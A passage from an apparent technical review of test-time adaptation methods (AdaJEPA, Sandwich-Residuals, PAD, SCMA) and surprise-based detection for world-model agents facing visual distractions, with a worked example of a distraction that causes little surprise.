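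*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to PAD, because it also adapts within one episode. It starts from a decoder-free world model that plans toward a goal image. After each short series of actions, one gradient step reduces the error between the predicted encoding of the next image and its real encoding. The update treats the real encoding as a fixed target, which discourages the model from giving every image the same encoding. In a task where the agent pushes a block onto a target, these updates clearly improved success under blur, pixel noise and dark lighting. Updating only the predictor helped less, since a visual distraction enters through the encoder.

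*Sandwich-Residuals* (Soni, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the correction small by freezing the whole world model and training about 100,000 parameters placed around its predictor. Across 21 changes in appearance, physics, shape and layout, this method reached 95% of the success rate of the best AdaJEPA variant. It did not improve success under blur in a maze, which stayed at 83.2%.

*What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the same shift to the predictions for every action recovers 91% of AdaJEPA's gain. Reusing the previous episode's shift lowered success by 26 percentage points compared with fitting a new one. The tests involved block shapes rather than visual distractions, but they suggest that some of what an agent learns in one episode may not help in the next.

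### Which results are zero-shot

Only the surprise methods are zero-shot, because they keep the agent's networks fixed at test time. SCMA, PAD, AdaJEPA and Sandwich-Residuals learn from the distracted images, so their scores are not evidence that an agent generalises to a distraction without learning from it first.

| Method | World model | Learning under the distraction | Test-time rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
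| Surprise recognition | Yes | None | No |
| PAD | No | Within one episode | No |
| AdaJEPA, Sandwich-Residuals | Yes | Within one episode | No |
| SCMA | Yes | 100,000 to 500,000 steps | Yes, in the main results |

### A distraction that causes little surprise

Surprise measures whether an image fits the model's forecast, not whether the agent has interpreted the image correctly. Suppose a poster hangs behind the walker from the start of the episode and makes the encoder infer a lean of 0.3 when the walker is upright. For simplicity, assume the inferred lean is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1.

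At the first frame, the memory is empty, so the forecast is vague (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The surprise is 1.85 with the poster and 1.81 without it, so the poster is almost impossible to detect.

The next forecast starts from a latent state that already contains the mistake. If the model carries 90% of it forward, the forecast is 0.27 and the encoder again infers 0.3. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, the surprise is

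$$\frac{(0.30-0.27)^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 0.045$$

An ordinary disagreement of one standard deviation would give 0.5. The poster therefore never triggers an alarm. But if the policy sets the torque to twice the lean, every torque is wrong by 0.6.

Adaptation doesn't necessarily help. If PAD infers the action from the change in lean, the constant error cancels out, because a change from 0.30 to 0.35 equals one from 0 to 0.05. AdaJEPA's loss measures the gap between 0.27 and 0.30, but its target is the real encoding, so training moves the prediction toward the mistaken value.

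The pixel check can miss the poster too. If clean images have an average error of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.003, the threshold is 0.035. A poster that covers 2% of the image and is wrong by 0.5 on every pixel raises the average error by 0.010 to 0.030, so the image passes. A large enough poster would make the image fail even if the poster had no effect on the policy.

Recolouring may cause a similar problem in practice. AdaJEPA gained much less when Wang and colleagues turned the block or the target red than when they added blur or noise. They suspect that the model uses colour to tell the block from the target. A red block still moves normally when pushed, so the model could predict its motion well but mistake it for the target.

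Delayed images are another example. A stale frame looks like any other clean image, so a check that ignores the memory can't detect the delay. The KL score does use the memory, but in the driving tests with several sensors, driving scores still fell almost steadily in all three tasks as the delay grew.
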